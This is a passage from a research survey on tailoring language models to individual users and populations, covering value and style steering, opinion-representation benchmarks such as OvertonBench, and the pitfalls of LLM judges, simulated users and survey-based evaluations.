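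The study tested ten models on 32 values and 500 prompts. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 moved furthest both toward and away from a value, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 moved little, especially when told to reject one. Gemma 3 was also the judge, so its own result may be less reliable.

The effect of prompting also differed between values. In one set of questions, answers averaged 6.5 for benevolence when the prompt favoured it and −3.3 when the prompt opposed it. For conformity, the averages were 7.1 and 4.7, so the models still endorsed it when told to reject it. Telling them to reject two components of conformity, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, lowered the average to −1.7.

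Prompting also works less well for combinations of values. Models combined similar values roughly as requested, but when the values were opposed, they tended to favour one. When a prompt set five values, the one marked as strongly positive largely determined the answer, and negative targets mostly just weakened a value.

Kim and colleagues also tried activation steering on Qwen3-32B, with strengths from −10 to 10, and found that it gave only limited control over the values. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports better results for persona traits. Its best method, which acts on all layers and computes a separate strength for each activation, outperformed prompting on all three models in one test. The limited control may therefore come partly from adding the same fixed amount everywhere.

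### Separating a user's preferences from the topic

For an individual, the paired texts can be the user's own writing and the model's neutral answers to the same tasks. But a film review contains plot details and stock phrases as well as the reviewer's preferences, and averaging its activations mixes them all together. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to pick out the words that depend on the user. For each token $y_t$ in one of the user's past texts, they compute

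$$\Delta_t = \log\frac{p(y_t \mid \text{task, the user's other texts, earlier tokens})}{p(y_t \mid \text{task, earlier tokens})}$$

Suppose a model gives the word "gem" a 4% chance in a review after reading the user's other reviews and a 1% chance without them. Then $\Delta_t$ is log 4, about 1.39, which is above the threshold of 1.0 that the researchers used for reviews. An actor's name that is equally likely with or without those reviews scores zero. A language model turns the words that pass the threshold into a short description of the user's preferences, which SteerX uses to compute the steering direction.

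The researchers applied SteerX to two existing methods. Contrastive activation steering (CAS) adds the difference between the user's texts and neutral ones to the activations. Context steering (COS) amplifies the change that the user's history makes to the logits. The table gives METEOR scores, which measure word overlap with the user's real text from 0 to 1, for 100 very active users in each task.

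| Method | Film reviews, Qwen3-8B | Reddit posts, Qwen3-8B | Film reviews, Qwen3-14B | Reddit posts, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user history | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Past texts in the prompt | 0.209 | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| CAS | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| CAS with SteerX | 0.214 | 0.194 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| COS | 0.217 | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.224 |
| COS with SteerX | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.224 | 0.233 |

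Putting past texts in the prompt produced most of the gain. Steering the activations added almost nothing, with or without SteerX. The clearest improvements came from changing the logits.

SteerX also does not fully separate a user's preferences from the topic. It uses only the two past texts most similar to the current request. These may share a subject, and words about that subject then look like preferences. For Reddit posts, scores peaked at a steering strength of about 0.2 to 0.3 and fell beyond that, as steering towards the user began to distort the content.

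### Why one direction doesn't capture a style

An author's style combines many habits, and a single vector can lose some of them. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite an author's text to reverse only one aspect at a time, such as tone, structure or figurative language. The difference between the original and each rewrite gave one direction per aspect. These directions partly overlapped and partly conflicted. If two of them were (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.8), their average would be (1, 0), which keeps only what they share.

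The A3S method gives more weight to components that are large and consistent across aspects. For each new text, it also raises the steering strength until the output repeats itself or fails to end, then lowers it. In tests on rewriting Reddit posts, tweets and longer texts, the version based on Qwen3-4B had the highest LUAR similarity to the target author, after the researchers excluded a simple prompt that had copied the author's wording. On Reddit posts, people preferred it to TinyStyler, a small model trained for this task, but TinyStyler had made the short texts 2.3 to 4.4 times as long, which may partly explain this preference.

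People also write differently in different situations. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) combines one vector for a user's lasting habits with others retrieved to suit the context. *FleetPilot* (2026) uses the user's history to choose a direction for each request, and also keeps relevant past texts in the prompt. Such methods could in principle keep the blunt employee's usual style out of a message to a bereaved colleague.

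### Predicting vectors and adapters from three texts

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, the October 2026 paper mentioned in the fine-tuning section, trains a network on many authors' texts. The network takes three research abstracts by one author and outputs a steering vector for each layer. A second network outputs the weights of a LoRA adapter. Neither network needs a training run for a new author.

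In the main test, Qwen3-4B wrote one abstract for each of 328 new authors, given an outline of the paper. A classifier predicted the author of each abstract, and an LLM judge compared the abstract with the real one.

| Method | Author identified | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 22.9% | 97.4% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Steering vector computed from texts | 26.2% | 95.1% |
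| Predicted steering vector | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapter | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| One adapter for all authors, with three abstracts in the prompt | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Real abstract | 41.5% | – |

The classifier identified 22.9% of authors from abstracts with no information about style, so it was partly recognising authors by their subjects. The predicted adapter closed nearly half of the gap between that rate and the rate for real abstracts, with little loss of quality. The shared adapter came closest to the real abstracts, but its output was often repetitive. The judge tends to favour text written by models, so only the differences between scores in its column are informative.

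An adapter's effect depends on what the model is writing, whereas the steering vector adds the same amount to every token. This difference may explain why the adapter did better. The researchers did not test whether the gains were specific to each author, so some of the gains could come from a general shift towards the way people wrote abstracts before chat models.

The computed and predicted vectors identified authors about equally well but were almost at right angles to each other. So even one author has no single correct style direction, and a vector's similarity to another vector is a poor test of its quality.

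The choice of layers mattered much more. In a separate test, adding the computed vector at layers 18 to 20 let the classifier identify 36% of authors. Adding it at all 36 layers reduced this to 2.5%. Each addition moved the activation by roughly a third of its length, so the shifts probably built up until the model could no longer write normally.

### Cost and reversibility

A steering vector takes little storage. Steering three layers of Qwen3-4B requires 7,680 numbers per user, while a typical small adapter needs about 41,000 for a single 2,560-by-2,560 weight matrix. A service can change the steering strength α for each answer, and setting it to zero restores the original model exactly. Fine-tuning all the weights offers neither of these controls, although a service can also switch off an adapter at any time.

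Other work partly offsets the saving on training. Subbiah and colleagues generated 5,000 answers for each trait before filtering, and then had to tune the layer and strength. VISPA took about 45 to 50 seconds per question to choose the values and write the comments on an older graphics processor. With its probes, 0.7% of comments were gibberish, compared with 11.9% with simple averages, but 17% of the text was still repetitive.

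Like weightless fine-tuning, steering requires access to the model's internals, so users of a hosted chat service can't apply it themselves. VISPA avoids this problem by steering a small open model and passing its comments to a closed one. This works for values, because a summary can preserve them, but the closed model still writes the final answer in its own voice.

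## Representing groups and whole populations

A steering vector or an adapter can fit a model to one author, but a polling company testing a questionnaire on a model needs answers that match those of a whole country. A default chat model doesn't provide them; its answers fit some groups' opinions better than others', even when a user asks it to speak for a particular group.

### Whose opinions the default answers match

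In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made the first large comparison of language models' answers with public opinion. They used OpinionQA, a dataset of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, with answers from more than 18,000 Americans. Models under-represented people aged 65 and over, Mormons and the widowed, as Li, Peris and colleagues (2023) recount in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*. GlobalOpinionQA, also from 2023, compares models' answers with national surveys. The models showed a Western bias, and asking a model to answer for a particular population could produce harmful stereotypes.

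Those models are long out of date. In a newer study, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote their own view on three questions, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answers represented it. Widely held views got slightly higher ratings than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.25. An earlier study of political slant covered seven of the same models, and its readers judged all seven to lean towards Democratic views.

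Language models can still represent some groups better than others when told which group to speak for. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (June 2026), Mahbub, Pei and Feng asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer political questions on behalf of Democrats, independents and Republicans. An LLM judge scored how well the answers represented each group, and the scores out of 5 were 4.75 for Democrats, 3.82 for independents and 2.80 for Republicans. The judge may have a political lean, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

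### Asking a model to speak for a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that prompts naming an identity group are likely to misrepresent the group in two ways. Much of the text that mentions a group comes from outsiders, so the model's answer may resemble an outsider's imitation of the group more than what its members say. The model also tends to repeat the group's most likely answer, which hides differences among its members. Their studies, with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities, found both problems in the four models tested.

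Naming a group in the prompt can move a model's answer in the right direction but overshoot, making it less accurate. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and the default model puts support at 40%. If naming the group raises the model's figure to 90%, the error grows from 20 percentage points to 30. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking the model's answers against real survey results with and without the group's name in the prompt. They also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, because a model that shows a clear difference there is reproducing a stereotype.

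Coherence maximisation gives the model more to go on than a name. Mahbub and colleagues rely on the fact that opinions hang together: if most people in a country hold a certain view on religion, some views on family life become more likely. The method works in four steps:

1. Collect claims about the group, such as that most Brazilians would give a certain answer to a survey question, and label each one true or false at random.
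2. Have a pretrained model estimate how probable each label is, given all the others. These estimates make up the coherence score.
3. Change labels one at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. Early in the search, some changes that lower it also stay, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. Put the labelled claims into a chat model's prompt as examples, together with the new question.

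The model gets no information about which labels are correct. The search uses a pretrained model because chat tuning narrows the spread of opinions a model gives. The table compares the result with a prompt that only describes the group and one whose labels come from the human data.

| Test with Llama 3.1 70B | Description only | Labels from the coherence search | Labels from human data |
|---|---|---|---|
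| GlobalOpinionQA, 13 countries | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA, three political affiliations | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Open-ended political answers, average judge score | 3.79 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

In the open-ended test, the score for Republicans rose from 2.80 to 3.88, while the score for Democrats, already high, barely moved.

The researchers tested whether coherence matters, or only the number of correct labels, by scrambling the labels until they were less coherent but equally accurate. They report that performance fell by roughly eight points on both survey datasets, but their detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA show a smaller drop, from 71.7% to 67.0%. Coherence helps by either figure, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

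The gains were also uneven. Turkey and Jordan benefited greatly, Nigeria and Russia showed no significant gain, and accuracy for Brazil fell. Among Americans, independents did not benefit significantly on the survey questions. For each of the three countries with the worst results, the researchers added four human answers to the questions where the search was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four answers were to randomly chosen questions. That is a very large effect for four answers, and some of it may be luck, because each of the four test runs used just one of the answers and the researchers had picked these countries for their poor scores.

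Another weakness of the survey tests is that they count a group's most common answer as the correct one, so a country that splits 51 to 49 gets the same label as one that splits 95 to 5. A model could score 100% while treating every Nigerian as if they held the majority view, which is the flattening that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned about.

Li and colleagues dropped the demographic labels and instead gave each OpinionQA respondent a list of 16 numbers that predicts their answers, much as reward factorisation gives each user a set of weights. The respondents fell into six clusters, each of which mixed people of different parties, races and levels of education. In one mostly Republican cluster, only 2% thought that more benefits for the poor would do at least a fair amount to reduce inequality, compared with 78% of all respondents. Because the method groups people who answer alike,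 its clusters are bound to look more united than real communities usually are. A small network then turned a person's or a cluster's numbers into extra tokens at the start of the prompt, which steered models 57% to 77% better than the best baseline. The method requires a record of people's past answers, which a service that knows only a user's age and country doesn't have.

### Combining models of separate communities

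*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate small model on text from each community. When a question comes in, every community model writes a comment, and a larger model draws on the comments to answer. VISPA, described in the previous section, has the same design but uses steering directions in place of community models. For a distributional answer, Modular Pluralism blends the answers that the communities would give:

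$$P(y) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(y)$$

$P_k(y)$ is the probability of answer *y* under community model *k*, and the weights $w_k$ add up to one.

Suppose 60% of a population belongs to community A, where 80% support a policy, and 40% belongs to community B, where 30% do. The blend correctly gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60% support. If B's model wrongly puts support at 50%, the blend gives 68%, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. Jo (2026) objects in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. For example, text from a community's websites or newspapers may overrepresent its most vocal members.

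The choice of weights can also distort the result. If a developer weights all models equally, A and B produce 55% support. Splitting A's model into two identical ones raises this to 63%, although nobody's opinion has changed. Wu and Bodhwani point out that population weights make sense only if the communities divide the population without overlap, and few real communities do. Weighting also cannot represent a community that has no model.

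A developer can inspect, replace or add a community model without retraining the rest, but the system has to run several models for every question.

### Training on the whole distribution of answers

If survey results are available, a developer can train a model to reproduce them directly. Jo did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and 1,506 questions from OpinionQA. For each question, training minimises

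$$-\sum_y P(y)\,\log Q(y)$$

where *P*(*y*) is the share of people who chose answer *y* and *Q*(*y*) is the model's probability for it. On one question about education spending, 53.8% of people called it a top priority, 34.0% important, 8.2% a lower priority and 3.9% something that should not be done. A model that gives exactly these shares has a loss of 1.03. One that gives each answer 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that puts 97% on the most popular answer has a loss of 2.14. Ordinary training on the most popular answer alone would push the model towards that last result.

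Jo measured the remaining error with the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability is in the wrong place and how far it has to move along the scale. Confusing "top priority" with "important" therefore adds less to the distance than confusing it with "should not be done". On questions not used in training, the trained model's average distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Raising the original model's temperature by the same amount for all questions reduced its distance to 0.17. A higher temperature adds no knowledge of public opinion, so more than half of the improvement may come from spreading probability more evenly across the answers.

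Training on one topic also improved the model's performance on others. Jo trained it on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others, and it improved in all but one pairing of training and test topic. The gains were largest between related topics. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID helped most with questions about trust in institutions.

Jo trained and tested the model only on the combined answers of all respondents, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained on Americans as a whole would do better on Nigerians, or on Americans over 65. Developers would need that evidence to use the method where surveys are scarce, and they have less need of a model where a good recent survey exists.

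Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo's second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which a panel of 100 people answers questions such as what people read besides books. Jo compared the model's answers with the panel's using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. Training reduced this distance only from 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions. For a fifth of these questions, the model still produced none of the panel's answers after training.

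Training also changed other abilities. The model trained on opinion polls became less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the one trained on *Family Feud* became more accurate. But the *Family Feud* model cut off about one in three of its short stories and told jokes without a punchline, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words. A larger model might be less affected, but Jo tested only this one.

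Training on a much wider range of tasks could avoid such narrow habits. *Spectrum Tuning*, a 2025 paper by Sorensen and colleagues, used more than 40 sources to build over 90 tasks that have many valid answers, from predicting individual people's preferences to generating random numbers. The model learns to continue a series of examples with new ones from the same distribution. On datasets it had not seen, it often matched the target distribution better than either the pretrained model or the ordinary chat version, and was easier to steer with examples. To represent a population missing from the training data, a developer could in principle put a few dozen of its members' answers in the prompt.

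### Several views in one answer

An Overton-style answer has to include the right views but doesn't have to get their percentages right. Chat tuning already moves models partway toward this. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a tuned model's longer answer often combines material that the pretrained model would spread over several shorter answers.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the ratings described at the start of this section to build OvertonBench, which measures how many views an answer covers. It has 60 questions, 15 political and 45 about subjects such as family, work and religion. Participants voted on whether they agreed with each other's statements. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate how well the answer represents them at least 4 out of 5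 on average. The score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. An answer that satisfied just one group per question would have scored 0.17. The score rises to 0.69 if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, so combining models would improve coverage considerably. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. Seven of the models covered none of them, and o4-mini covered two, which together accounted for about two thirds of the participants.

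These scores look worse than they are, because some of the viewpoints belong to very few people. Only about 60 people answered each question, yet the algorithm found 19 viewpoints on firing government workers. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints, but only 6.8% of participants held them. That is about four people, so each viewpoint probably belonged to one person. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, which raises the average to 0.48. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored lower than that, so they often failed to satisfy even the largest group.

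Newer models have scores only from automated versions of the test. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings for the political questions, which gave scores of 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The same method had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from human ratings by 0.10, so only the largest of these differences is meaningful.

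Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several views without being asked. The models list their perspectives and then summarise them. Training rewards them mainly for how many views on a reference list they match, with a smaller reward for not repeating themselves. Each perspective can match only one reference view, so a vague sentence can't count several times. Without the smaller reward, answers kept getting longer during training because extra text raised the chance of a match.

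| System | Match with the reference views (own test) | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked for several views | 27.3% | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to give several views | 47.2% | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, rebuilt with newer models | 39.2% | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2% | 0.441 |

Fu and colleagues drew their own test from the same collection of views as their training data, which favours the trained model. On the adjusted OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, training still clearly improved the small model, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only a prompt. For most users of a strong model, asking for several views is easier than training.

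Models can raise the same topics as people but miss many of their views on them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by models with reviews by people. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as different personas, its reviews touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. All the models covered far fewer of the perspectives that people took on those topics.

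### Which views count, and who decides

A model can raise its coverage by listing as many views as possible, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the listed views that people support. If people hold four views and a model lists six, three of which match, coverage is 75% and validity is 50%. Somebody has to draw up the list of views that people are said to hold, and both figures depend on that list.

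For OvertonBench, the participants determined the list of views that an answer should include. This takes the decision away from developers, which is an advantage on contested political questions. But any view that formed a cluster counted, whether or not the evidence supported it. The method would work badly for a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, because a cluster of believers would be enough to get their view into the answer. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing questions of value over questions of fact. The participants were also all in the United States. For the benchmark's question "Should women be mostly homemakers?", a sample from Jordan or Japan would probably produce a different list.

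Fu and colleagues used a language model to generate their reference views, and people only reviewed them afterwards. Reviewers can remove a bad view from the list, but they are less likely to notice that one is missing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favour the values of majority groups.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* gives two tests of whether a view is reasonable, evidence and popular support, and a view can pass one but fail the other. A developer who relies on evidence has to appoint someone to judge it, while one who relies on popular support has to pick a population and set a threshold. Wu and Bodhwani ask that datasets at least record who proposed each view, who approved it and who objected. They also suggest asking several well-sampled groups which views each considers reasonable. They surveyed 70 works and found none that tested Overton pluralism separately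 by country or subgroup.

Some developers aim for political neutrality instead, but a neutral answer can be bland and represent nobody's view. Among the seven models in both studies, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted to readers, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. With so few models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the result is a reason to measure neutrality and coverage separately, but it does not prove that they conflict.

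### Choosing a form for the task

A researcher who wants to test a survey needs the full distribution of answers, including the unpopular ones. A single error figure can hide the loss of unpopular answers. If a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the prediction omits the answer that one person in ten gave. Averages over a whole population can also hide errors about the groups within it, which the next section covers.

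Someone who asks for advice needs something other than an answer sampled from the population's views. Another OvertonBench question is whether children should look after their parents in old age. Suppose 50% of people say yes, 30% say it depends on the family and 20% say no. A model that matched these shares would tell half its users that they had a duty and a fifth that they had none, and it could give the same person a different answer on another day. The user would not learn what other people think or what follows from their own beliefs.

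A person who hasn't made up their mind is better served by an answer that sets out the main views and the reasons for each. A devout person may want to know what their tradition teaches. This calls for steerable pluralism and a model that can describe the disagreements within that tradition. But the model shouldn't assume from a passing remark that a user wants this kind of answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the views people hold once a user had revealed their own. Someone who mentions their religion while asking about care homes may still want to hear the other side, so the model can ask which kind of answer they would like.

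## How to tell whether tailoring worked

After asking users which kind of answer they want, a developer still has to test whether the model gives it to them. Several common tests can give good scores to a model that suits hardly anyone.

### Errors that cancel out

A model can match a whole population's distribution of answers exactly and still get every group's distribution wrong. In the example from Wu and Bodhwani in the first section, two equal-sized groups choose an option at rates of 80% and 20%, and the model swaps the two rates. Its total variation distance from the people's answers is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group, so scoring each group separately reveals the error.

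Researchers must then decide how to combine the separate scores. Suppose a model is off by 2 percentage points for 900 city residents and by 30 for 100 rural ones. The error is 4.8 points averaged over people, 16 averaged over groups, and 30 for the worst-served group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend choosing the figure that matches the claim a study makes. They also warn that a model can come close to every group and still miss the differences between them. If 55% of one country and 45% of another support a policy, a model that puts both at 50% is only 5 points off for each, but it makes the two countries look identical.

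Small samples limit what these tests can detect. A measured share of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 25 respondents and about 4 with 400.

Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a group of real people to compare the model with. Some of the 29 covered more than one combination of form and group.

| Form of pluralism | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
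|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The claim that a model's answer covers the views within a particular country or subgroup therefore has the least human evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the survey's strict criteria may partly explain this gap.

### Language models as judges of one person's taste

Only the user can say for certain whether an answer suits them, but researchers often ask an LLM judge to guess from a description of the user. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), an early test of this method, found that these guesses agreed poorly with people's actual preferences. The judge did better when it could report its certainty, and on the cases it was most certain about, it outperformed other people making the same guess.

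A person's past decisions should be more informative than a description of that person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained raters compare pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings described earlier. The raters could prefer either reply or neither. Language models then received up to eight of one rater's decisions and predicted others by that rater. In a wrong-person control, the examples came from a different rater.

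| What the judge saw | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Another rater's decisions | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| The rater's own decisions | 47.7% | 51.5% |

The last two rows exclude replies that only one rater judged. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

The wrong-person control shows that the judge learned something about each rater, but the gain was only 3 to 4 points. Always predicting a rater's most common verdict worked about as well as the personalised judge. When raters disagreed with the majority, the judge predicted their verdict 36–37% of the time, barely better than a random guess. The best recommended setup also gave the judge the raters' spoken explanations of their decisions, which raised accuracy to 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. But He and colleagues picked it from 64 setups using the same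 test items, so these figures are probably a little high.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, compared LLM judges' ratings with those of people using a real tool. Their system, MyScholarQA, writes literature reports tailored to a researcher's own papers, and it scored well in automated tests with simulated users. When 21 researchers tried it in 90-minute interviews, they were satisfied with 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports. They also found nine kinds of error that the automated tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated what the researcher knew. LLM judges never predicted the researchers' satisfaction better than a rule that always guesses the most common rating. Balepur and colleagues also checked 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading language-technology conference, and only two included studies with real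 users.

LLM judges can also overrate personalisation. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), models drew facts about 50 users from their real conversations and used them to tailor new replies. Human raters thought the tailored reply was no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges widely rated it as better. Some of the facts were wrong. One model inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French. However, the human raters were not the users themselves, who might have judged the replies differently.

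Some studies report much closer agreement between judges and people because they test something easier. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of a group of graduate students 90% of the time. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), agreement reached 97.5% when the judge and the human raters both scored answers against a written list of personal requirements. These tests measure whether a judge applies a description the way other readers would, but not whether the description fits the user.

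Even people struggle to judge on someone else's behalf. In a very small test reported in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people comparing answers from the viewpoint of an invented user agreed only 40% of the time. If researchers have to use an LLM judge, they should have it compare answers. *PersEvalBench* (2026) found five judges unreliable at deciding whether a single answer had used someone's history properly, but much better at choosing between two.

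### Simulated users

Much of the evidence for personal reward models comes from simulated users, so it depends on how closely those users resemble real people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", which are language models that each imitate one real person. Each twin's prompt contained that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and shopping.

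| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. This measure rewards safe guesses. If half of a group answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answers 5, a model that always answers 4 has an accuracy of 0.83 without telling anyone apart. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers is a better test of whether the model can tell people apart, and it was weak even with 500 answers.

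Simulated users also behave differently from real people in conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, a role that language models usually fill. They scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour and ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. Simulated customers gave all their details at once and rarely complained about mistakes, so the service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the service too highly afterwards; GPT-5.1's ratings, for example, were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

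Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer relying on them could overlook problems that affect those users most.

Adding detail to a simulated user's profile may not solve the problem. Harry and Feng (2026) prove in *Personas Are Not People* that, under two assumptions, fixed profiles can't reproduce behaviour that depends on both the people and their circumstances. If a profile describes the blunt employee as blunt, the simulated user would approve of a two-line email to anybody, including a bereaved colleague, to whom the real employee would never send one.

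### Questionnaires that give unstable answers

Researchers often test which country's values a model reflects by giving it a survey written for people, but the result can depend on how they lay out the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

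A model can appear to have a preference because the test gives it no neutral option. Earlier work concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also obtained a ranking of countries when the model had to favour one side. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries.

They also prompted models to answer as people from 15 countries would. Even with optimised prompts, the models' answers differed from people's answers 1.9 times as much, on average, as different countries' answers differed from each other. For these questions, a survey from a different country would have been a better guide to a country's answers than the model.

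Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, propose a check that researchers can run before interpreting a result. They compute

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{s_{\text{seed}}+s_{\text{prompt}}}{s_{\text{models}}}$$

where $s_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of one model's answers when it repeats the same question, $s_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across rewordings of the instructions, and $s_{\text{models}}$ is the standard deviation between models' average answers. If the ratio is above 1, the noise exceeds the differences between models. This happened for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%, and for GPT-4o on six of ten questions. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on a standard map of world values, about as far as some countries are from each other.

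The ratio can exceed 1 even when a model's answers are fairly consistent. If all the models agree on a question, even slight noise will exceed the differences between them. Adding the two kinds of noise also gives a higher figure than combining them as independent errors. With values of 0.4 and 0.7, the sum is 1.1, but the combined standard deviation is about 0.8. The models' general location on the map was more robust than their exact positions. With neutral instructions, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its "self-expression" half, consistent with earlier findings of a Western lean.

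### Leaderboards and individual rankings

A public leaderboard combines many people's votes, so its top model may not be the best one for a particular user. In the study of 115 Arena voters by Gârbacea and colleagues (see the section on prompting), individual voters' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 under one formula and 0.04 under another. Under the second formula, the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of the voters.

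Noise alone could produce low correlations. Someone with 25 votes on 20 models sees each model only 2.5 times on average, and a model they prefer 60% of the time will still lose two comparisons in a row 16% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes and 18% of the variation in each person's ranking were signal, the expected correlation would be the square root of 0.18, or about 0.42, close to the reported 0.43. The reported 95% confidence interval for this average, 0.39 to 0.48, reflects the number of voters and doesn't correct for noise within each person's ranking.

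To help separate personal taste from noise, researchers could split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves produce similar rankings. They could also shuffle the votes among the voters and recompute the correlations. If shuffled voters diverge from the leaderboard as much as real ones do, the divergence is not evidence of personal taste.

Gârbacea and colleagues found that people's topics and writing style helped predict their rankings. Using them reduced the error by 35% under the first formula and 12% under the second, compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. That is better evidence of lasting differences, but the test covered only 18 people, and the researchers chose their prediction models based on how well the models performed on those same people.

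### The same score by a different route

An organisation may want a model to make the same decisions as its staff, and for the same reasons. Suppose a bank's staff give an applicant's income a weight of 3 and their repayment history a weight of 1, while a model reverses the weights. The model and the staff will agree about applicants who are strong on both factors or weak on both. If most applicants are like that, the model will look accurate, even though it would treat someone with a high income and a poor repayment history very differently than the staff would.

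Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, expose such differences by estimating the weights behind each set of decisions. They fit the same kind of regression to the organisation's past decisions and to the model's, then compare the two lists of weights:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_{\text{org}}\cdot w_{\text{model}}}{\lVert w_{\text{org}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{model}}\rVert}$$

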